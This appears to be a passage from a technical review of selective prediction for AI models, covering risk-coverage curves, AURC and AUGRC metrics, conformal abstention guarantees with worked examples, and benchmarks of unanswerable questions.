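Sorting answers can't make any of them right, so a model's accuracy limits how good its curve can be. Let *a* be its accuracy when it answers everything and *c* the coverage. If *c* is no larger than *a*, a perfect ordering lets it answer only questions it gets right. If *c* is larger, it answers all the questions it gets right and has to fill the remaining places with errors. The highest possible accuracy on the answered questions is therefore

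the smaller of 1 and *a* ÷ *c*

This is the perfect-ordering bound. Model C has an accuracy of 0.6, so at a coverage of 0.8 the bound is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, or six right answers out of eight. C gets five, or 0.625. At a coverage of 0.6 the bound is 1, and C gets 0.667.

The bound uses the model's own forced answers as the reference. Under this standard, the model should answer a question if its forced answer is right and decline if that answer is wrong. At 70% coverage, the bound is 100% for model A from the first section and 76% for model B, although both got 71% of their answers right.

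The excess AURC is the AURC minus the area for a perfect ordering, which equals the average distance between the real curve and the bound. If C's six right answers came first, its selective risk would be zero up to 60% coverage and then 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, for an area of 0.113. Its excess is therefore 0.138. Geifman and colleagues introduced this subtraction so that researchers could compare results across problems, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Cattelan and Silva, in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), divide the excess by the excess of a random ordering, so a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Model C scores 0.138 ÷ (0.4 − 0.113) = 0.48, so its confidence ordering is about halfway between random and perfect.

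### Why real systems fall short of the bound

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the distance between the curve and the bound the selective-classification gap and trace it to five sources.

- Irreducible noise. Some inputs don't determine their answer, so even an ideal classifier is sometimes wrong about them.
- Approximation error. The model may be too simple to learn the best rule, and so makes errors that a better model would avoid.
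- Ranking error. The confidence score puts some answers that are likely to be wrong above others that are likely to be right.
- Statistical noise. A finite test set gives only an estimate of the curve. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.
- Practical slack. Training may stop short of the best version of the model, and the inputs in use may differ from those in training. Tied scores and a badly placed cut-off add to this.

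Irreducible noise can create a large gap between a system's accuracy and the bound even when the ordering is sound. In the earlier example, a system has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The bound at 60% coverage is 100% accuracy, but the system will get about 36 answers right whichever 60 questions it chooses. Reaching the bound would require predicting the outcome of each chance event.

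The five terms together give an upper limit on the gap rather than dividing it into shares. Suppose each of C's ten questions has a clear answer that a better model could give. At 80% coverage, C's gap is 12.5 percentage points. Ranking error alone accounts for all of it, because a perfect ordering would raise accuracy from 62.5% to 75%. But three of the eight answers are wrong, so approximation error, taken as the accuracy that an ideal classifier would add on those eight questions, is another 37.5 points. The two terms add up to 50 points, four times the gap. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact and that the gap is hard to attribute uniquely. Their list is more useful for deciding what to test than for measuring how much each cause contributes.

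The researchers tested the sources one at a time. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, the gap grew when they added noise that blurred the crescents together, and when they replaced a small neural network with a simpler model. Among real photographs, those whose human labellers disagreed most gave the worst curves. The gap also widened as the researchers corrupted test images more heavily, and when they tested a cancer detector on tissue slides from a hospital absent from its training data. In those conditions, the confidence score was no longer a reliable way to identify the easy cases.

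Rabanser and Papernot also ran a smaller test on the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. They used multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the first word of the answer as the confidence score. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the smaller version had an accuracy of 59.6% and an excess AURC of 0.107, while the larger had an accuracy of 74.5% and an excess AURC of 0.082. They conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. However, the excess for a random ordering also falls as accuracy rises, in this case from about 0.308 to 0.219. On Cattelan and Silva's scale, the smaller version therefore scores 0.35 and the larger one 0.37. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, both score about 0.35. The larger model was more accurate, but by this measure its confidence scores were no better at separating right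 answers from wrong ones.

The difficulty of the questions made a much larger difference. For the smaller version, the excess was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ordering has an average excess of at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so confidence was nearly useless on the noisy questions. The researchers chose the quarters by how much humans and language models agreed on the answers. Some questions in the noisy quarter may therefore have clear answers that models tend to get wrong. Errors on those questions would come from missing knowledge rather than irreducible noise.

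### Why recalibration leaves the curve where it is

A system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match its share of right answers, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8. Developers often correct an overconfident model after training by passing its scores through a formula. If the formula always gives a higher output for a higher score, the answers stay in the same order. C's scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93 might become 0.80, 0.72 and 0.66, but the same three questions still come first and the third answer is still wrong, so every point on the curve, the AURC and the gap are unchanged.

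*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of this work, reports a test on CIFAR-100 with three networks of increasing size. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, divides all of a network's raw outputs by one number before turning them into probabilities. The ensemble averages the outputs of five separately trained copies of the network. Each cell gives the calibration error followed by the gap, and lower is better for both.

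| | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.142 / 0.086 | 0.052 / 0.033 | 0.066 / 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 / 0.085 | 0.045 / 0.033 | 0.050 / 0.032 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.019 / 0.065 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.030 / 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but almost none of the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter because averaging changes how the answers are ranked. Averaging also changes some of the answers, so part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy.

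The gap moved slightly under temperature scaling because the method can reorder answers by confidence when there are more than two options. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has a leading option and two equal lower ones, while the other has two nearly equal options and a third far lower. The first input has the higher confidence score before scaling, 0.576 to 0.512, but the lower one after the raw outputs are divided by 3, 0.411 to 0.428. Such swaps need a particular pattern of outputs and are rare. Some other corrections make the order worse, such as histogram binning, which loses the order of answers within a range by giving them all the same score.

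To check whether a better ranking was available, the researchers also trained a second network to predict the first one's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset with ten categories, the second network gained little advantage over the original confidence score as training went on. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models, it gained a good deal, so the features contained information about likely errors that the score didn't use. Geifman and colleagues had found a related loss during training, in which a finished CIFAR-100 network ranked its most confident predictions less well than versions saved partway through.

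Recalibration is still useful for choosing a cut-off on the curve, because a system can apply Chow's rule only if its scores are accurate probabilities. But the curve improves only if the scores get better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

### How much should a confident error count?

The AURC gives the most weight to errors near the top of the order. C's first error, in third place, raises the selective risk at eight of the ten points, and raises it most where the fewest questions are answered. It contributes 0.143 of the total 0.251, while the error in tenth place contributes 0.010. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), which uses the AURC for language models, gives the exact weight of each error as a sum of fractions. With 1,000 questions, an error in first place counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*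 (2025) gives the corresponding formula for infinitely many questions, where the weight grows without limit towards the top.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this weighting can reverse a comparison between models. They use the failure AUROC as a plain measure of ordering. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. C's six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in 17 of them, so its failure AUROC is 0.71. The table compares C with two other invented models, listing each model's answers from most to least confident, with R for right and W for wrong.

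| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answers | RRWRRWRWRW | WRRRRRRWWW | RRRWWWWRRW |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.251 | 0.358 | 0.317 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.205 |

D is at least as accurate as the other two and has the best failure AUROC, but it has the worst AURC because its most confident answer is wrong.

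The last row shows the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalised risk is the hallucination rate from the first section under another name, and it equals coverage times selective risk. The AUGRC averages it over all levels of coverage. An error in first place then counts about twice as much as one in the middle, instead of 11 times. The result depends only on accuracy and the failure AUROC:

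AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

For C, the AUGRC is 7/24 × 0.24 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15. C would score 0.08 with a perfect ordering, and its misplaced answers add the other 0.07. Raising either accuracy or the failure AUROC always lowers the AUGRC. If an evaluator draws one question at random to set the cut-off and another at random to test the system, the AUGRC is the chance that the system answers the second one wrongly.

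Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the six datasets, and both rankings were stable when the test images were repeatedly resampled. On CIFAR-10, one method had better accuracy and a better ordering than another but a worse AURC. The first method made 446 errors, and four very confident ones caused the main peaks in its curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels. A few wrong labels can therefore determine which method has the lower AURC.

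*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers the AUGRC but keeps the excess AURC, because the AUGRC gives less weight to low coverage, the study's focus. The two measures ranked its methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is compatible with the results on images, since two rankings can agree closely overall and still put different methods first. If a system will answer only the few cases it is surest of, confident errors are the ones that matter, and D is a bad choice. But the AURC gives the most weight to low coverage, where the curve is estimated from the fewest answers, so the AUGRC is safer for a general comparison.

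### Choosing a point on the curve

A system in use has one cut-off, and neither the curve nor the area under it determines where that should be. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses 0.5, C would score highest by answering nine questions, for 6 − 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 points. If each error loses 3 points, it would score highest by answering only the first two, for 2 points. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* describes a method in which the user sets a target for selective risk and an algorithm searches for a cut-off that meets it.

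An average over all cut-offs can also favour the wrong system for a particular use. C has a lower AURC and AUGRC than E, but if a user wants answers to only 30% of the questions, E makes no errors and C gets one in three wrong. At 80% coverage, C is better, with a selective risk of 37.5% against 50%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a real example, in which a method that did well at 50–70% coverage had a good area under the curve but was not the best at 80%. Researchers therefore often report selective risk at fixed coverage levels as well. *Knowing When Not to Answer* uses 80% and 90%, and *ShiftGuard* adds 50% and 70%.

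The usual curve also counts every error equally, so a missed tumour counts the same as a false alarm. *Not Just How Much, But Where* deals with this by drawing a separate curve for the critical cases that a system misses. Rabanser and Papernot note that their bound would need a new form if some errors were weighted more heavily than others.

### When there is only one point

To draw the curve, an evaluator needs an answer and a confidence score for every question, including those the system would decline. An image classifier produces both automatically, but a language model that replies "I don't know" gives neither, so the evaluator can plot only one point for it. Claude 3 Sonnet's results on SimpleQA put it at 25% coverage and 77% selective risk. The evaluator can't tell from that point whether the model's risk would be higher or lower at 50% coverage, or how far the model is from its own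 bound, which depends on its accuracy when it answers every question.

Changing the instructions can produce more points, such as one for each stated penalty if the model responds to penalties. But those points may not come from a single ranking of the questions, since the model may answer a question under a strict rule and decline it under a lenient one. The evaluator can instead forbid abstention and collect an answer and a score for each question. The curve then describes the model under that prompt combined with the evaluator's selection rule, not the model's own decisions to abstain. The evaluator can plot those decisions as a point beside the curve. If the point has a higher selective risk than the curve at the same coverage, the evaluator's rule chooses which questions to answer better than the model does.

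The evaluator must also choose the score used to rank answers. The probability of the first word, the model's stated confidence and the agreement between repeated answers can rank the same answers differently, and so give different curves for the same model. Rabanser and Papernot say that researchers have not fully agreed on how to turn a language model's probabilities into a score for abstention, and that small changes to the examples in a prompt can outweigh the effects they want to measure. Their language-model tests use only multiple-choice questions.

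### Counting every error as ignorance

The perfect-ordering bound depends on the model's accuracy. A model that can answer only 10 of 100 questions correctly, and declines the other 90, matches its bound exactly, as does a model that can answer 90 and declines the other 10. The AURC and AUGRC penalise the weaker model for its lower accuracy, but all 90 of its abstentions still count as correct. That is reasonable if abstentions are judged against what the model is able to answer, but not if they are judged against what it was entitled to answer.

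Lucky guesses distort the bound in the opposite direction. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 40. It will get about 70 right, so the bound on its accuracy at 70% coverage is 100%. But no confidence score can tell which 10 guesses will be right. At that coverage, the best the model can do is answer the 60 questions it knows and 10 of the others, getting about 62.5 of the 70 right, or 89%. The 11-point gap looks like a failure of the confidence score, although no score could be expected to rank the answers better.

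A wrong forced answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge, either. Suppose a model gives the wrong year when asked directly when a treaty was signed, but gives the right year when summarizing the war that the treaty ended. An evaluator who draws the curve from the direct questions will count an abstention on the treaty as correct, while one who takes the summary as evidence of knowledge will count it as over-abstention.

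## What does a conformal guarantee promise about abstention?

Conformal methods choose a cut-off on a confidence score so that the expected error rate on future questions stays within a limit, however poor the score is. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing these methods in the late 1990s to produce sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a stated probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to other kinds of error, and several methods for abstention build on that version.

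### Choosing the cut-off

The developer needs a calibration set of questions with known answers, and has to assume that these questions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The next question is then no more likely to be hard, or unusual in any other way, than one from the calibration set. Questions drawn at random from one large pool are exchangeable, but questions about this week's news are not exchangeable with a calibration set written last year.

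Suppose the calibration set has *n* questions, and the system may answer at most a share α of all questions wrongly, with abstentions not counted as wrong answers. If the developer could also grade the system's answer to the next question, they would have *n* + 1 graded questions and could pick the lowest cut-off at which the system answers at most a share α of them wrongly. The next question is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly would be at most α.

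In practice the developer can't grade the next answer in advance, so the rule assumes the worst and counts it as an error. The developer chooses the lowest cut-off at which

(calibration errors + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Assuming the worst makes this cut-off at least as strict as the imaginary one. A stricter cut-off only turns some answers into abstentions, so it never adds an error. The chance of a wrong answer to the next question is therefore still at most α.

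With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the errors plus one can't exceed 10, so the rule allows at most 9 calibration errors. Here is an invented example:

| Cut-off on the score | Questions answered | Answered wrongly | (Errors + 1) ÷ 100 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 | 3% | yes |
| 0.7 | 60 | 5 | 6% | yes |
| 0.5 | 75 | 9 | 10% | yes |
| 0.3 | 88 | 16 | 17% | no |
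| 0 | 99 | 24 | 25% | no |

The developer would choose 0.5 from these cut-offs. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, or even a useful one, for the limit to hold. If it ranks answers badly, errors turn up early in the order and the system has to abstain more.

If the calibration set is too small, the system must decline every question. Even with no errors, the left-hand side of the rule is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so a limit of 10% requires at least 9 questions, a limit of 5% at least 19 and a limit of 1% at least 99. When the set is large enough, the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the expected error rate is at most 2 ÷ (*n* + 1) below the limit, which puts it between 8% and 10% in the example.

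The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. A developer usually has only one calibration set. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% limit, about one set in six would give a cut-off with a true error rate above 13%, offset by lower rates from other sets. In a test on medical images with 1,000 calibration examples, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average error of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many individual splits therefore exceeded the 10% limit.

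### Conformal abstention for language models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) used this rule to decide when a language model should say "I don't know".

1. The model gives its main answer, always choosing the most likely next word, and then answers ten more times with some randomness.
2. The same model rates how similar the main answer is to each of the other ten, given the question. The number of close matches, called the match count, is the confidence score. A cheaper version asks in a single prompt how many of the ten agree, and averages the possible replies according to their probabilities.
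3. For each calibration question, an automatic matching rule decides whether the main answer agrees with the known one.
4. The conformal rule turns these scores and grades into a cut-off.
5. On a new question, the system gives the main answer if its score reaches the cut-off, and abstains if it doesn't.

The researchers tested Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, on two sets of questions. TriviaQA questions have short factual answers. Temporal Sequences contains puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, given where other people saw them. The model often answers these at length. The table shows the results with the largest calibration sets, 800 questions for TriviaQA and 3,200 for Temporal Sequences. The last column is the selective risk, calculated from the two columns before it.

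| Questions and limit | Score | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7% |
| | Averaged count | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% | 3% |
| | Averaged count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 14.0% | 16% |
| | Averaged count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
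| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | none answered |
| | Averaged count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |

The system met the limit in every row, but in one row it did so by declining every question, probably because the match count takes only whole values. If too many answers are wrong even when all ten samples match, the only stricter option is to answer nothing. The averaged count can take values in between, so the cut-off can be set more finely. For Temporal Sequences, the researchers also tried using the probability of the answer's text as the score. At the 5% limit, the system then abstained on 61% of the puzzles, because a long answer has a low probability whether or not it is right. With 10 or 15 calibration questions and a 5% limit, it abstained on everything whichever score it used, as the formula requires for any calibration set smaller than 19.

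On TriviaQA with the 10% limit, the averaged count led the system to decline two thirds of the questions. About 20% of its remaining answers were wrong, which is no better than when it answered nearly everything. The system met the limit by answering less often, without picking out its more reliable answers. The test set had only about 200 questions, so the true error rate could be several points higher or lower. On Temporal Sequences, abstaining did make the remaining answers more reliable.

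### Wrong answers among all questions or among those answered

The guarantee limits the hallucination rate, not the selective risk. As Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out, a system that always abstains satisfies any limit because its hallucination rate is zero. A system that is wrong 20% of the time could meet a 10% limit by tossing a coin before each question and answering only on heads. In the example with 99 calibration questions, the system answers 75 at the chosen cut-off and gets 9 of them wrong, a selective risk of 12%.

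The right kind of limit depends on who needs it. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong answers its staff will receive per thousand queries needs a limit on errors among all questions. Someone who has just received an answer needs to know how often the system is wrong when it answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue for limiting the error rate among answered questions because the user can see whether the system answered.

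Selective risk is harder to control because a stricter cut-off can raise it. Model C in the previous section had a selective risk of 25% when it answered four questions and 33% when it answered only the first three. The proof above assumes that a stricter cut-off never raises the risk, so it doesn't apply here. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property the rule can miss its target by almost any amount.

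*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) rewrites the condition to avoid dividing by the number of answers. With a limit of α, each wrong answer counts as 1 − α, each right answer as −α and each abstention as 0, and the average must not exceed zero. At a 10% limit, nine right answers offset each wrong one. However, the guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee for finite sets but allows some excess over the limit, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of calibration questions. Always abstaining satisfies the rewritten condition too, since the average is then zero.

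A limit on selective risk also forces a minimum amount of abstention. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates it from the model's error rate when it answers everything, μ. If μ is above the limit α, the system must decline at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of the questions. In Kotte's tests on TriviaQA, five small and medium-sized open models were wrong 44.1% of the time on average. Out of 100 questions, a perfect selection would keep all 55.9 right answers and could add 6.2 wrong ones before reaching a selective risk of 10%, so it would have to decline 37.9. This is the perfect-ordering bound from the previous section, solved for coverage. To keep errors below 10% of all questions, the same system would have to decline only 34.1. On Natural Questions, a harder set based on real web searches, the models were wrong 80.4% of the time and would have to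 decline at least 78.2%.

With real confidence scores, a model has to abstain more than this minimum, and often no cut-off passes. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. At the stricter limits, the best of three statistical tests found an acceptable cut-off in only 80.

### Two methods from 2026 for the answers a user receives

Xu and colleagues first fix how often the system answers. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 50%, the developer sorts the answers from least to most uncertain and sets the cut-off at the 50th. If no scores are tied, the next answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others, so the system has a 50% chance of giving it. Xu and colleagues call this the participation guarantee.

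They then use Bayes' rule to bound the chance that an answer is right when the system gives one. Suppose 60 of the 99 calibration answers are right, and 45 of those 60 pass the cut-off. After a small correction, the share of right answers that pass is 45 ÷ 61. Multiplying this by the model's accuracy, 60 ÷ 99, and dividing by the highest participation rate the formula allows, 0.51, gives a bound of 88%. This is slightly below the 90% (45 out of 50) seen in the calibration set.

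The formula for this conditional-correctness guarantee uses the model's true accuracy, but Xu and colleagues insert its accuracy on the calibration set, which is only an estimate. With 99 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 55% could easily score 61%, and putting 55% into the formula lowers the bound from 88% to 80%. The result is therefore closer to a careful estimate than to a strict guarantee. In their test on simple factual questions, though, the measured correctness stayed above the calculated bound over a wide range of cut-offs.

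The "geometry" in the title refers to the confidence score, which starts from the probabilities of the words in the answer and adjusts them using signals from inside the model, such as how strongly the parts that store facts change the representation of the question. A small program learns the adjustment from labelled answers. On six datasets covering general facts, science, mathematics and common sense, with participation rates from 10% to 90%, this score gave the highest average correctness, 75.0%. Its advantage over eight other scores varied widely. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its failure AUROC was 0.86 against 0.70 for the next best, but on CommonsenseQA it was 0.72 against 0.71. The other scores were not trained on labelled answers, so part of the advantage may come from the labels.

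Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit selective risk directly. "Alignment" in their title means only that an answer matches the reference answer. For each possible cut-off, their method counts the calibration answers that pass and the errors among them, then calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with those counts. It picks the most permissive cut-off whose upper estimate is within the limit. If none qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

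For example, suppose 100 calibration answers pass a cut-off and 5 of them are wrong. At 95% confidence, an exact calculation puts the true error rate at no more than 10.2%, so the cut-off fails a 10% limit. With 4 errors it would pass. Hoeffding's formula, which is simpler, gives a looser bound of 17.2% for the same 5 errors.

Unlike the promise in conformal risk control, this one limits the chance of being misled by an unlucky calibration set. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the calibration set will lead either to a cut-off that meets the limit or to no cut-off. Because the 95% includes cases with no cut-off, fewer than 95% of the cut-offs found may meet the limit. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% limit, the exact method found no cut-off for the model Vicuna-13B in 86 of 100 random splits. In the other 14, the system answered only 4.1% of the questions and was wrong on an average of 5.5%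 of them, above the limit.

Stronger models did better. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 8.8% of the time when it answered everything. With a 5% limit, the exact method let it answer 62% of the questions with a selective risk of 4.0%, while Hoeffding's formula gave no cut-off in any of the 100 splits. Across the seven models, measured error rates were nearly always below the limit. But the proof doesn't fully cover these experiments. It requires the developer to fix a list of cut-offs in advance and to test each one more strictly the longer the list is. In the experiments, every score in the calibration set was tried as a cut-off at the full error allowance, and the search continued after a cut-off had failed.

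### What the guarantee says about knowledge

Models A and B from the first section have identical records, so they meet the same limits, whether a limit applies to all questions or only to those answered. But A withheld 25 right answers and B only 3. Neither kind of limit penalises over-abstention, and both count a lucky guess as a success. The formula that Xu and colleagues use does include the share of right answers that pass the cut-off, which is relevant to over-abstention. In the example, that share means the system would withhold 15 of 60 right answers. This measures over-abstention against forced answers, including lucky guesses.

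The guarantee is relative to the labels in the calibration set and the rule that decides whether an answer matches. In the tests by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, a TriviaQA answer counted as right if it included at least half the words of the reference answer. For Temporal Sequences, the language model itself rated how similar the two answers were, and a rating of 7 or more counted as a match. After checking 100 pairs by hand, the researchers calculated that this grading could understate the true error rate by up to five percentage points. With the limit set at 5%, the measured error rate was 3.5%, so the true rate could be as high as 8.5%.

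The choice of grading rule can change results even more. Kotte counted a TriviaQA answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, and found an average error rate of 44.1%. Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer whose sentence similarity to the reference was above 0.6, and three of the same models had error rates of 16.3%, 12.5% and 8.8%. The two studies may also have used different prompts and questions, but the size of the gap suggests that much of it comes from the grading. A 20% limit on selective risk would require heavy abstention under Kotte's rule and none under Dong and Shinnou's.

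Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested this dependence on labels with models that translate questions into database queries. The usual way to grade a query is to run it on one database and check whether it returns the same table as the reference query. A query with a different meaning from the reference can pass this check by coincidence. For example, a query for customers in Paris returns the same table as one for customers in France if every customer in France in that database lives in Paris.

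The researchers calibrated a system to answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly according to this check. When two database experts judged the answers without seeing the automatic grades, the error rates were 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. A stricter check, which runs each query on several databases, didn't solve the problem. The experts judged 15–18% of the answers it accepted to be wrong, but only about 36% of those it rejected. In many of the other rejected cases, the question was ambiguous or the reference query itself appeared to be faulty. The conformal calculation was sound, but it controlled the rate of disagreement with the automatic check, which was about half the error rate the experts found.

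### An average over questions

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee holds only on average over questions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. A guarantee that holds only on average is called marginal, while one that held for each patient would be conditional.

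Results on medical questions in English and Arabic suggest how large such differences can be. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about in each language. It got 9.8% of those wrong in English and 35.4% in Arabic. The two sets contained different questions, so language may not explain the whole gap. With equal numbers of questions in each language, the model would answer 4.5% of all questions wrongly, which satisfies a 5% limit even though more than a third of its Arabic answers would be wrong.

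No method can give a useful conditional guarantee without making assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that, when cases vary continuously, a method can achieve an assumption-free guarantee only by giving prediction ranges that are infinitely wide on average. The calibration set almost never contains the exact case at hand, so unless the developer assumes that similar cases behave alike, the data can't rule out that this case is an exception. The same reasoning applies to abstention. If the chance of a wrong answer had to be below 10% for every question, the system could answer a question missing from its calibration set at most 10% of the time, because the model might always get that question wrong.

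Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker promise, covering every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases. A developer can achieve this by setting a stricter overall limit. For example, an overall limit of 1% keeps wrong answers to at most 10% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the questions, even if all the errors fall in one such group. With 99 calibration questions, the 1% limit allows no errors among them. For prediction ranges, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this simple approach.

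A developer can provide a useful guarantee by naming the groups in advance, for example by calibrating separately for Arabic and English. Each group needs enough calibration questions of its own, and the guarantee is still an average within the group. An Arabic-speaking user can learn from it how often the system answers Arabic questions wrongly, but not whether it should have answered their particular question. An evaluator therefore can't use a conformal guarantee to label a single abstention as correct or over-abstention.

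### When the questions change

The guarantee also fails if new questions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose a cut-off lets through wrong answers on 5% of easy questions and 15% of hard ones. If the calibration set is half easy and half hard, the overall rate is 10%. If users later ask four hard questions for every easy one, the same model and cut-off give a rate of 13%.

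If the developer knows how the mix has changed, they can restore the limit by giving the hard calibration questions more weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some such changes, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops a version for data that are not exchangeable. But the model's confidence can also change while the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested sets of possible answers calibrated to contain the right one 90% of the time. After the surrounding context changed, the sets contained it only 74% of the time.

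Another remedy is to keep adjusting the cut-off as the system learns which of its answers were wrong. Kotte tested this on 16 transfers, in which the calibration questions came from one dataset and the new ones from another. A fixed cut-off broke the limit in 14 of them, and so did the adjusted one at every speed of adjustment. With gradual change over time, adjustment cut the rate of violations from 60% to 4%. However, the formula as printed lowers the cut-off after an error and raises it after a right answer, which is backwards for a system that answers when its score is above the cut-off. If the experiments used that formula, we can learn little from them about adaptive methods in general. A separate monitor, which received the correct answer even to questions the system had declined, approved none of the 16 transfers. Where the limit was attainable, the monitor let the system answer 65–97%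 of the questions.

A deployed system rarely gets such complete feedback, because nobody grades the answers it withheld. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that learns from partial feedback and makes no assumption about how the questions change. Its guarantee applies to selective risk over a long run of questions, with an allowance for excess errors that halves each time the number of questions quadruples. Someone still has to find out whether the answers were right, which is easy when a model writes a program that fails to run but much harder when it gives a drug dose to a user who had no other way to find it.

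## Can the questions a system should decline be fixed without testing that system?

Nobody can know today who will lead France in 2040, so a model that names someone is guessing. An evaluator can label such a question "should abstain" before testing any model and apply the same label to all of them. The evaluator can set labels like this in three ways: by asking whether the question has an answer, whether the documents given to the model contain it, or whether the model's training data included it.

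### Questions without an answer

A large and varied collection of unanswerable questions comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more from mathematics and science tests by deleting the information needed to solve each problem. The result has over 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds, mixed with answerable ones:

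- questions to which nobody has an agreed answer
- questions that assume something false
- questions that lack a necessary detail, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the dose depends on its unstated weight
- questions whose intended meaning is unclear
- questions whose answer depends on personal opinion
- questions whose answer has changed since the models' training

The benchmark counts "I don't know", a caveat, a partial answer or a note about the missing detail as abstention. A small language model judged whether each reply met this definition. It was 88% accurate on a sample labelled by people, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

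Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and mainly reported the share of unanswerable questions on which each one abstained. This share ranged from nearly all on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters performed about equally. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained on average 24% less than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. When a question left out a necessary detail, they often invented it. Their reasoning expressed more doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer.

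Studies from 2026 mostly link reasoning to worse abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that open reasoning models tended to do worse on abstention tasks, and that they reasoned at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 robot instructions, each with an image. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the named object was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. In the GPT-5.4 family, model size had little effect on abstention, while more reasoning reduced it.

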